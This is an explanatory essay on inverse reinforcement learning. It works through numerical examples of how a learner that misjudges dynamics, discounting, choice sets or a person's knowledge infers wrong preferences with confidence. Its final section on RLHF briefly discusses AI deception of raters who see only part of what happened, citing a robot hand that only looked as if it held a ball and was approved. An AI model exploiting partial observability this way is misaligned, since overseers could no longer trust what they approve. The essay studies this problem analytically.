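# How errors in a learner's model lead it to infer the wrong preferences with confidence

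## How a machine infers what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, the machine, called the learner, is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function, which it never observes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In his formulation, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) repeat in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner works out which reward function an agent is optimising from a record of the agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the agent's environment.

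Biologists have used the method to study animals. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, where finding a good driver is easier than writing a formula for good driving. Russell has also proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values. That proposal is the main reason people who work on AI safety care about the method's errors, because a powerful system that inferred the wrong values would act on them.

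In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers who thought the approach promising, warned that nobody can record human values directly, only behaviour, and that training a learner to predict behaviour does not directly reward it for getting the values right. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that this person loves boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100.

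### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. In driving, a state is the car's position and heading, and an action is a signal to the steering or the brakes. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Braking, for example, nearly always slows the car on a dry road but often fails to on ice. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each combination of state, action and next state.

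Rewards arrive over time, and most models count the later ones for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a course of behaviour earns the return

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

so that at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 3.5. The value of an action in a given state, written Q*(s, a), is the return someone can expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. It depends on the dynamics and the discount factor as well as on the reward, so a learner that is wrong about either of them will misjudge what an action was worth to the person who took it.

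A reward function with a separate number for every possible situation on a road is far too big to learn from a few drives. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut it down by writing it as a weighted sum of known features, a feature being a measured property of the situation:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

The designer chooses the features and the learner estimates the weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a small grid containing a rug. The three weights are for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose each rug square counts −1 and the goal +10 (these numbers are made up and ignore dirt and discounting). Then a straight route over three rug squares scores 7 and a detour around the rug scores 10. A person who demonstrates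 the detour gives the learner some reason to make the rug's weight negative.

### From a choice to a reward

How much reason depends on the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function produces the person's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal. People slip, though, and a learner that assumes perfection has no way to treat a slip as a slip. Much later work assumes Boltzmann rationality instead: a person picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Jeon and colleagues use, someone with reward function r picks option c from the choice set C with probability

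P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. For single actions in a longer sequence, Q*(s, a) takes the place of r(c).

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available. The Boltzmann formula gives the distribution that assumes the least beyond this (the one with maximum entropy), and a wider margin means a smaller β. In a related model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this model with a choice of trains. A traveller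 with limited patience for planning may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes, because one missed connection would cancel the time saved. They write that most algorithms in the field assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy.

The learner then runs the formula in reverse, by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

Here P(r) is the prior, the learner's credence in reward function r before seeing the choice, and Z is a constant that makes the credences sum to one. A candidate reward function gains credence if it made the observed choice more probable than its rivals did. For a series of choices, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices. This requires the choices to be independent given the reward function, which Ramachandran and Amir achieve by assuming that the person's policy stays fixed over time. They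 also argue for keeping the whole distribution over reward functions, since behaviour seldom contains enough information to single one out.

The scheme stretches a long way beyond demonstrations. When someone hits a robot's off switch, Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between two courses of events: the robot stops where it is and stays there, or it carries on with what it was about to do. The plainest case is a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. With only A and B in the choice set, the formula becomes

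P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

and the rest of the inference stays exactly as it was. Developers of chatbots fit this same two-option formula to people's judgements of which of two answers they prefer.

Here is one inference from start to finish, with a model that happens to be correct. A canteen serves dishes A and B on 100 days, and one regular picks A on 88 of them. Take β = 1. The formula gives the odds of choosing A as exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap that fits best is

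r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 1.99

and A is worth about 2 units more than B to this person. (A unit has no meaning outside the formula. It is the gap at which someone with β = 1 prefers one dish at odds of about 2.7 to 1.)

Suppose the learner considers only three hypotheses, a gap of 1, 2 or 3, and gives them equal prior credence. Under these hypotheses, the chance of picking A is 73, 88 and 95 per cent respectively. If the regular picks A on nine of the first ten days, the learner's credences move to 19, 45 and 36 per cent, so it is still quite uncertain. After all 100 days, with 88 choices of A, it gives 98 per cent credence to a gap of 2 and about 0.1 per cent to a gap of 1.

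### What the learner assumes before it sees any data

That calculation used a good deal that was not in the hundred lunches. In the standard set-up the designer supplies all of the following, and the learner takes it as true:

- The dynamics. An action reveals a preference only through what it leads to, so the learner needs the right probabilities for the consequences, and also the right discount factor for consequences that come late.
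- The options the person had. In a comparison these are on display. In a demonstration the learner has to suppose them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a supposed choice set may be the wrong one. If the person could not in fact take some action, a learner that thinks they could may conclude that they strongly wanted to avoid it.
- What the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans give the case of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes full knowledge will infer that the person wanted a walk.
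- The features. The inferred reward can depend only on what the designer chose to measure. If the canteen's records leave out prices, the learner cannot discover that its regular is short of money.
- How rational the person is. The 88 lunches fix only the product of β and the gap. At β = 2 the same record makes A worth 1 unit more than B, and at β = 0.5 it makes A worth 4 units more.

The prior is also an assumption, but often a milder one, because enough data will usually overwhelm a prior that gives the truth some probability. Data do not correct the assumptions in the list in the same way, because the learner uses them to interpret every new lunch.

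### Noise, ambiguity and misspecification

An inferred reward can differ from the true one for three reasons that are easy to run together, and they call for different responses.

Random noise is the least troubling source of error. The regular's 12 choices of B are noise because a person with a gap of 2 sometimes picks B, and the formula includes how often this happens. Noise makes the estimate uncertain, but the uncertainty shrinks as lunches accumulate. The standard error is about 0.3 units after 100 lunches and would be about 0.03 after 10,000.

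Under partial identifiability, several reward functions explain the data equally well even when the learner's model is correct. If A is worth 2 and B nothing, the learner should see 88 choices of A in 100. It should see the same if A is worth 12 and B is worth 10, so no number of lunches will separate the two cases. Ng and Russell described an extreme form of this, which they called degeneracy. Any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, and the set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. This ambiguity does not by itself make a Bayesian learner overconfident, because the learner keeps its credence spread over the functions it cannot tell apart. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard behavioural models the ambiguity does no harm so long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it,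 but they could not guarantee this for a new environment.

A learner's model is misspecified when no setting of it matches the process that produced the data. Suppose the canteen adds a third dish, C, and the regular picks A over B on 88 days in 100 and B over C on 88 days in another 100. Under the Boltzmann model, the gap between A and C must then be about 4, and the regular should pick A over C about 98 times in 100. Suppose the count is only 60, because the canteen sells C at half price on the days when it serves C beside A, and the learner has no feature for price. No values for the three dishes can reproduce all three counts, but the learner still returns the values that fit best. These put A about 0.7 above B and B about 0.7 above C, and predict counts of 67, 67 and 81, all of which are wrong. The first hundred lunches had correctly put the gap between A and B at 2, but the unrecorded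 discount on C has shrunk that estimate to about a third of its size. More days of the same lunches would make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

Comparing the predictions with the counts would at least reveal the problem. With two dishes, even that check fails, because a single gap can match any frequency. If the regular always wanted A but the kitchen had run out of it on those 12 days, a gap of 2 would fit the record perfectly and still be far too small.

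Models of human behaviour are normally misspecified to some degree. Skalse and Abate point out that real human behaviour differs observably from what the standard models generate, and they doubt that anyone will ever write a behavioural model free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model yields a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

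### The inferred reward as a proxy

People who worry about machines pursuing the wrong objective often cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in a paper on Britain's recent monetary troubles, which he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 and later reprinted in a book (Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*). Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income, but the relationship then broke down. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", meaning pressure from an authority trying to use the regularity for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person recollection that a blog reposted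 without giving its origin, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the mechanism with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, people would marry and have children without rings. Steele adds that spurious correlations are a separate issue. The link between rings and births was real as long as nobody tried to use it to change the birth rate.

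An inferred reward, like the ring sales, is a proxy for something the learner cannot observe, but it may be a bad proxy from the start. The learner that watched someone walk to a closed café wrongly inferred that the person valued the walk, before any system had optimised anything. Optimisation can then add to this error in ways that depend on which variant of Goodhart's law applies.

Careful optimisation does not correct a mistaken inference either. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner uncertain about the reward can minimise its expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by its credences. The theorem is correct, but the expected loss depends on the learner's own credences. If the learner has wrongly become confident that a person wants walks, the policy with the smallest expected loss is to arrange more walks.

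## When the learner is wrong about what actions lead to

People choose an action based on both what they want and what they expect it to lead to. Someone who keeps away from a pond may hate getting wet, or may simply think the bank is slippery. The behavior looks the same either way, so a learner can tell the two apart only by using its own estimate of how slippery the bank is. If that estimate is wrong, the learner will also be wrong about how the person feels about water.

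The formula for the value of an action shows where the mistake ends up. In a form close to the one that Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use, it reads

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

where the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are the dynamics, V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, and the sum runs over every state that might come next. How often a person picks one action over another tells the learner how far apart the Q-values of the two actions are, and no more than that. To get from Q to R, the learner works out the second term from its own dynamics and takes it away. Whatever remains it counts as reward. So if the learner expects an action to turn out better than the person does, the remainder comes out too low, and the learner concludes that the person dislikes the action or something it leads to.

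Behaviour alone does not determine how to divide Q between the two terms. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count 321 unknown numbers (rewards, dynamics and discount factor) for a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, while a complete record of behaviour supplies 20. The standard set-up closes most of this gap by fixing the dynamics and the discount factor in advance. One can also fix the reward and infer beliefs about the dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then used the players' serves to infer how they believed each direction of serve would affect their chances of winning.

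### A pond and a detour

Suppose a person can walk home along the bank of a pond or take a detour that reduces their reward by 2 units. Falling in would reduce it by 20, and the person thinks the chance of that is 0.2, so walking along the bank has an expected loss of 4. The detour is better by 2, so under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 the person takes it 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88 per cent, of the time.

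The learner watches many walks, sees the 88 per cent and correctly works back to a gap of 2. It also knows that the detour costs 2. But it assumes that the chance of falling in is only 0.05, so it needs a cost c that satisfies

0.05 × c − 2 = 2

and the answer is c = 80. The learner concludes that falling in is four times as bad for this person as it really is.

The general rule follows from setting the person's gap equal to the learner's. Let p be the probability that the person believes, q the probability that the learner assumes, d the cost of the detour, c the true cost of falling in and ĉ the inferred one. Then

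p·c − d = q·ĉ − d

The detour drops out, which leaves

inferred cost = true cost × believed probability ÷ assumed probability

or 20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 80. An error in the other direction shrinks the cost. A learner that assumed 0.4 would infer a cost of 10.

The inferred cost depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so rare events cause the most trouble. A learner that puts a hazard at 1 in 1,000 when the person puts it at 1 in 100 is off by less than one percentage point, but it will infer a cost ten times too high. The record of behaviour won't do much to correct the estimate. If the bank gives way one time in five, then in 100 walks the person takes it about 12 times and falls in two or three times, which is little data for estimating a probability. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards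 and Dynamics* that experts demonstrate desired behaviour in desired states, so their demonstrations often contain too little about everything else to yield an accurate model of the dynamics. For instance, a good driver's record contains very little data on skidding.

In the pond example, the learner can adjust only its estimate of how much the person dislikes falling in, so the whole error goes into that estimate. A learner that could adjust more might correctly keep that dislike at 20 units but wrongly infer that the person also dislikes the path itself by 3 units. This would fit the walks equally well, because 0.05 × 20 + 3 − 2 also makes 2.

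### Wrong about the pond, or wrong about the person

The believed probability in the rule is the person's, and the assumed probability is the learner's guess at it. Most learners estimate the real probability and assume that the person believes the same. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. This assumption makes the problem easier because the learner needs only one set of dynamics, but it allows two different mistakes.

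In one version of the story, the bank gives way one time in five. The person knows this from living beside the pond for years. The learner, relying on an old survey made in a dry summer, wrongly believes it gives way one time in twenty.

In the other version, the survey is accurate and the real chance is 0.05, but the person, who once saw a neighbour go in, believes it is 0.2. The learner is now right about the world but wrong about what the person believes. Steinhardt and Evans give the everyday example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may falsely believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what they prefer.

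Herman and colleagues include this distinction in their problem statement, which treats the person's reward function, the person's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns. Both versions of the pond example produce 88 per cent detours and lead the learner to infer a cost of 80, but a new survey of the bank would correct the error only in the first. In the second, it would confirm a figure that the learner already has right. The learner needs the probability that the person believes, even if it is false, to infer the reward, and the real probability to plan well on the person's behalf. If it used the villager's exaggerated estimate of the danger at the bank for both, it would infer the correct cost of 20 but give bad advice about the path.

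A person can also underestimate a risk. If the bank gives way one time in five but the person thinks the chance is only one in twenty, they expect a loss of 1 from taking the path, and they take the detour 27 per cent of the time. A learner that knows the real probability, and assumes the person knows it too, infers that falling in is a loss of only 5 to them. It would then lead them past hazards that they would try hard to avoid if they knew about them. This seems the more worrying direction, since the learner concludes that the person doesn't mind a danger when they are actually unaware of it.

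### Why good imitation does not vouch for the reward

Suppose the learner now has to choose a route at the same pond, using the same wrong survey. It multiplies its assumed probability by its inferred cost, gets 0.05 × 80 = 4, compares this with the detour's 2 and takes the detour. The person also gets 4, from 0.2 × 20, and makes the same choice. The learner's errors in probability and cost cancel exactly because it chose the cost that gave the correct product.

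The errors still cancel under tests that look fairly demanding. If roadworks raise the cost of the detour to 5, the person will take it only 27 per cent of the time, and the learner will predict this correctly although it has never seen a detour at that cost. Checking the predictions against held-out walks would not reveal the errors either. The predictions remain right as long as the chance of falling in doesn't change, either in fact or in the learner's model.

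Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. Take any record of behaviour and let the reward for each action simply be the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants, because it has absorbed all the consequences of the actions as well as the reward for them. At the pond it gives −0.13 for the detour and −2.13 for the path, as if the person liked detours for their own sake. Put up a fence so that nobody can fall in, and the person will take the detour about 12 per cent of the time. The logarithmic reward still predicts 88. (The learner that put the cost of falling in at 80 gets the fence right, since 80 times zero is zero. A wrong reward need not be wrong everywhere.)

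The same caution applies to real successes. Rawat and Rust report what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Nothing suggests that the inferred preferences are badly wrong. But the recommended routes presumably use much the same roads as the trips, and on those roads the improvement could be just as large even if the engineers had misjudged how long hills take and the model had treated part of that error as a dislike of hills.

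In the version where the person is mistaken, the cancelling does harm at the pond itself. The real expected loss from walking along the bank is 0.05 × 20 = 1, compared with a loss of 2 from the detour, so the person would be better off on the bank. The learner has an accurate survey and could have told them so. Instead, it mistakes the effect of their false belief for a strong dislike of water and recommends the detour, repeating their mistake.

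Whether these errors matter depends on what the inferred preferences are used for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that if the goal is only to imitate an expert, it isn't essential for the inferred preferences to match the expert's real ones, as long as they help the imitation. The match is needed when the machine is meant to serve the person whose preferences it infers.

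### At the stream

Now the same person comes to a stream. The person and the learner both correctly put the chance of falling in at 0.1, and the detour carries a loss of 5. The true expected loss on the direct route is 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the direct route is better by 3. The learner still thinks that falling in carries a loss of 80, so it computes an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 = 8 and chooses the detour. Left alone, the person would take the detour about 5 per cent of the time, but the learner predicts 95 per cent.

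| | Pond | Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling in, as the person believes it | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of falling in, as the learner assumes it | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the detour | 2 | 5 |
| Expected loss on the direct route, for the person | 4 | 2 |
| Expected loss on the direct route, as the learner computes it | 4 | 8 |
| How often the person takes the detour | 88% | 5% |
| How often the learner predicts it | 88% | 95% |

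The learner's model of the stream was correct, and this exposed the error it had made at the pond. If the learner had also underestimated the stream's danger fourfold, at 0.025, it would have computed 0.025 × 80 = 2 and chosen well. Errors in the dynamics cancel as long as the learner is wrong by the same factor everywhere, and they show up when the factor changes.

Correcting the learner's model can therefore make its behaviour worse if the inferred reward is left unchanged. Suppose engineers discover an error in the survey of the pond and correct the probability from 0.05 to 0.2. The learner's expected loss at the pond rises from 4 to 16, and it will now accept detours eight times as long as the original one to avoid the bank, even though the person's own expected loss there is only 4. The engineers would have to discard the inferred reward and infer it again from the original walks.

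People infer rewards, instead of copying behaviour directly, largely because they hope to use them under new conditions, so restricting a learner to the conditions it learned in would defeat much of the purpose. Rawat and Rust describe an example from economics, a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict what would happen if the tax were cut. Machine learning researchers have the same aim, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes that some new environments have dynamics that amplify even small errors in the inferred reward.

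A learned reward can fail abruptly when the dynamics change. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. One method had rewarded movements that a second network could not distinguish from the demonstrator's. That reward depended on the dynamics of a body with four working legs, and the ant failed completely. Another method tried to separate what the demonstrator wanted from what the original body made possible, and with that reward the ant learned a new crawling gait. The proof behind this method assumes deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, conditions that Rawat and Rust say economic applications rarely satisfy.

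### Impatience has the same effect

In the formula for Q, the discount factor γ stands directly in front of the expected consequences, so a wrong γ distorts the reward in much the same way as a wrong probability. Suppose someone can do a chore today, at a cost of 2, that brings them 10 units ten days later. They discount at γ = 0.9 a day, which makes the payoff worth about 3.5 today, and they do the chore 82 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 has to explain the same 82 per cent with someone more patient. It infers a payoff of about 3.9 instead of 10. For a payoff n days away, the rule is

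inferred payoff = true payoff × (person's γ ÷ assumed γ)ⁿ

The exponent makes this error grow quickly with delay. At thirty days, the learner would estimate the value of a payoff of 10 at about 0.6 and conclude that the person hardly cares about anything a month away, when the person does care but is impatient.

Again, the errors cancel for chores with a ten-day wait, but not when the wait changes. If the person is offered the same payoff tomorrow for a cost of 5, they accept 98 per cent of the time, because the payoff is worth 9 to them today. The learner estimates that it is worth 3.8 to them, so it expects them to accept about 23 per cent of the time.

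Behaviour can reveal the discount factor under some conditions. Rawat and Rust mention rational expectations together with certain restrictions on the reward, but these are further assumptions about the person.

People may also discount in a way that no single γ captures. Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the learner has to infer how much finishing is worth to her. One model assumed that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it had wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that finishing was worth less than 1 unit to her. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate effort and so keep putting off a task that they do want done. That model never became confident that she did not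 care. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate moved back almost to where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise.

### Reported cases

In the clearest test, Reddy and colleagues (2018) simulated users who had to reach a target on a 49-square grid using four buttons, one for each direction. The users were wrong about what the buttons did, in the same way everywhere on the grid. For example, a user might press "left" and move down. The learner knew what each button really did and assumed the users did too. The users chose nearly optimally given their beliefs about the buttons, but a learner that treats each actual movement as the intended one will look for the target in the wrong places. To evaluate the inferred reward, the researchers optimised a policy for it and measured how much true reward the policy collected. Standard inverse reinforcement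 learning failed to recover usable rewards, but the same algorithm recovered accurate ones when given an estimate of the users' beliefs about the buttons.

That comparison is good evidence about the cause, since only the assumed dynamics changed and the algorithm stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because few are as confused as someone whose buttons have been scrambled. To see whether real users have similar false beliefs, the researchers asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often. Their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game with weaker forces than for the real one, as though they underestimated gravity. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 6.4 for the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but 2.8 for the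 statement that the game carried out their intended actions. They landed successfully far more often when a program translated each command into one that would have the effect they seemed to expect.

The players clearly knew the goal but had trouble reaching it. A learner that assumed they understood the physics would have had to explain the crashes differently, perhaps by heavy random noise or a weak dislike of crashing. The researchers did not run that inference. They tested whether the program could help the players, so their results support the premise that people act on wrong dynamics but do not show how far the inferred goal would have shifted. The players also need not have held false beliefs in the ordinary sense. The researchers suggest that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler model because the full one is too much work.

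The usual driving example is a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in another car with different technical characteristics. A driver whose car stops quickly can brake late, and a learner that assumes weaker brakes could infer that the driver does not much mind overrunning the line. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the two cars as motivation but does not report a case from the road. It cites several earlier experiments in which learners performed worse when their dynamics differed from the demonstrator's, and it proves a limit on how much worse they can perform. Worse performance alone does not show that the learner inferred the wrong goal, because it may just be copying manoeuvres that do not work in its own car. Partly for this reason, Viano and colleagues let the reward depend only on where the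 car ends up. They argue that how good it is to brake at a given moment depends on the brakes, so a learner should not try to recover a reward for braking itself.

Errors in the learner's model can also distort what it infers from pairwise comparisons, even though the person only judges finished results and does not have to control anything. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, show that this happens when part of the situation is hidden. Their motivating case is a chatbot that sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals, beliefs or mood. To connect the user's judgements with what was going on at the time, the learner has to estimate the hidden state from a learned model of how such states change. An error in that model distorts the estimate of the hidden state, then the measured features of each conversation,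 and finally the inferred reward. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that part of the possible error in the reward vanishes as people supply more comparisons, but the part that depends on the accuracy of the model of how hidden states change remains.

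## When the learner is wrong about what the person could do or know

A choice is evidence about someone's preferences only relative to the options they turned down. The Boltzmann formula includes those options in the sum in the denominator, so a learner that puts the wrong ones there will misread the choice even if it gets the dynamics right. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that stocks a cheap packet of peanuts in dull wrapping and an expensive packet in flashy wrapping, with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that this person likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

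Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper prefers the flashy packet by 2 units and that they prefer the dull one by 2 units. If it assumes both packets were available, it gives the purchase of the flashy packet a probability of 88 per cent under the first hypothesis and 12 per cent under the second. One purchase therefore raises its credence in the first hypothesis from 50 to 88 per cent, and three purchases raise it to 99.8 per cent. But only the flashy packet was actually available. The shopper was certain to buy it under either hypothesis, so the learner should have stayed at 50 per cent however many purchases it saw.

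Most shoppers presumably notice the dull packet on some trips. If this shopper prefers it by 2 units but notices it only half the time, they will buy the flashy packet on 56 per cent of trips, and the learner will infer a slight preference for flashy packaging. The learner will get even the direction of the preference right only if the shopper notices the dull packet on more than 57 per cent of trips.

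A learner can mistake an involuntary action for a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that studies a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the learner uses an off-the-shelf program to label the actions in the video, it will probably treat the pilot's blow as a decision and therefore as evidence about the pilot's values. Whether the reflex is evidence about those values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand, which the learner never observes.

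### Which errors do the most harm

The learner's list of options may be too short, too long, or wrong in both directions, with some real options missing and some imaginary ones added. Freedman and colleagues also ask whether the best option on either list was open to the person. They set aside cases where the person picks something that is not on the learner's list, because the learner then observes a choice it had considered impossible and can fall back on some safe default. That leaves five classes of error. (A sixth combination cannot occur, since a list that is merely too short contains nothing that the person lacked.)

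To compare the classes, the researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across four 20×20 grids, from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right, with lava in between. The learner knew that reaching the goal was worth 2 units but had to infer two other weights, one for lava and one for each step. For every class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid, 24 in all. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set, and the researchers ran the inference twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one.

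They compared the results on two measures, entropy change and regret. The entropy change measures how much more concentrated the learner's credences became under the wrong choice set, so a positive number means overconfidence. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the wrong inference instead of the one the learner would have made with the right choice set. Regret can be negative because a single demonstration leaves a lot of uncertainty even with the right choice set, and an error sometimes pushes the learner towards the truth by chance.

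| The learner's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| Wrong in both directions | Yes | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| Wrong in both directions | No | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class. Using the wrong choice set usually changed the learner's credences, but not by enough to change its route's score. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which was 24.7.

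Freedman and colleagues trace these disasters to cases where the person's choice was the worst option on the learner's list. In their example, the person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and both through lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list omits the other route but includes shorter routes with less lava, which the person could not have taken. The person therefore appears to have chosen the longest route with the most lava over every better one. The learner infers that the person wants to spend as long as possible on the grid and touch as much lava as possible, when the person wants the opposite.

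The effects on confidence are harder to explain. With the peanuts, a longer list made the learner more confident, as one might expect, since a person who has turned down more alternatives has usually revealed more. In the grids, a longer list tended to make the learner less confident, and the researchers do not explain why. The choice sets there were random samples of routes that would be best under some reward function, which the researchers call unrealistic, so there is little reason to expect the same tendency elsewhere.

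They did test one error that people might plausibly make. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where one finishes. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route that crossed lava, the learner wrongly inferred that they had considered the safe route and rejected it. The entropy change was −0.614, so the learner was underconfident, but its inference was still bad enough to produce a regret of 0.666, a third of what reaching the goal was worth.

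Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average, making expected regret exactly zero, if two conditions hold. First, the person must make the same choice whichever of the possible choice sets they have. Second, for any two sets A and B, the person having A while the learner assumes B must be as likely as the person having B while the learner assumes A. Swapping the sets then turns a loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows of the table mirror each other. The theorem doesn't apply to the peanut example, because a shopper who noticed both packets would have bought the other one. The second condition is also hard to meet, because a designer who habitually lists too many options will not list too few equally often.

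The researchers suggest that designers should err towards long lists of options, since the worst failures occurred when the learner's list lacked some of the person's real options. This seems sensible when the person had at least two options, because a long list will then include a worse one that the person turned down, which stops the learner from concluding the exact opposite of the truth. The peanut shopper had only one option, so in that case a long list causes the error. A long list also makes it less likely that the person will ever do something that isn't on it, which would be the clearest sign to the learner that its list is wrong.

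### What the person did not know

Steinhardt and Evans's traveller, who walks to a closed café, could do everything the learner supposed, but did not know that the café had closed. The traveller thought a drink was likely, while the learner puts the chance at zero. At the pond, the learner could make up for assuming too low a probability by inferring a stronger dislike of the outcome, but no value for a drink, however large, can explain a trip with no chance of getting one. The learner has to explain the trip by something it did provide, such as the walk. It therefore invents a new preference instead of exaggerating a real one, and learns nothing about the traveller's wish for a drink.

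People can also know more than the learner thinks. Someone who walks past an open café because they know its coffee machine is broken will look like someone who doesn't care for coffee. Forgetting can mislead the learner too. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords. A learner might infer that this person wants to reset passwords. A model that allows for limited information won't necessarily fix this, because people forget some strings of characters and not others, and standard models don't represent this.

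Steinhardt and Evans accept that a learner can treat the person as fully informed in narrow tasks, such as picking a favourite photo from a display. Comparing two answers from a chatbot is also such a task, as long as the person only has to judge what is on the screen.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

People often judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing everything relevant to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's judgements and then train the system to maximise it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that users rate ChatGPT's answers even though it can read web pages they never see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was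 supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked on video as if it were holding it, and the raters approved.

Lang and colleagues model this as follows. The system produces a course of events s. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what may have happened. The rater's comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula, but with expected returns under this belief in place of the real ones. The standard method assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it attributes to each course of events the return

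G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s))·G(s′)

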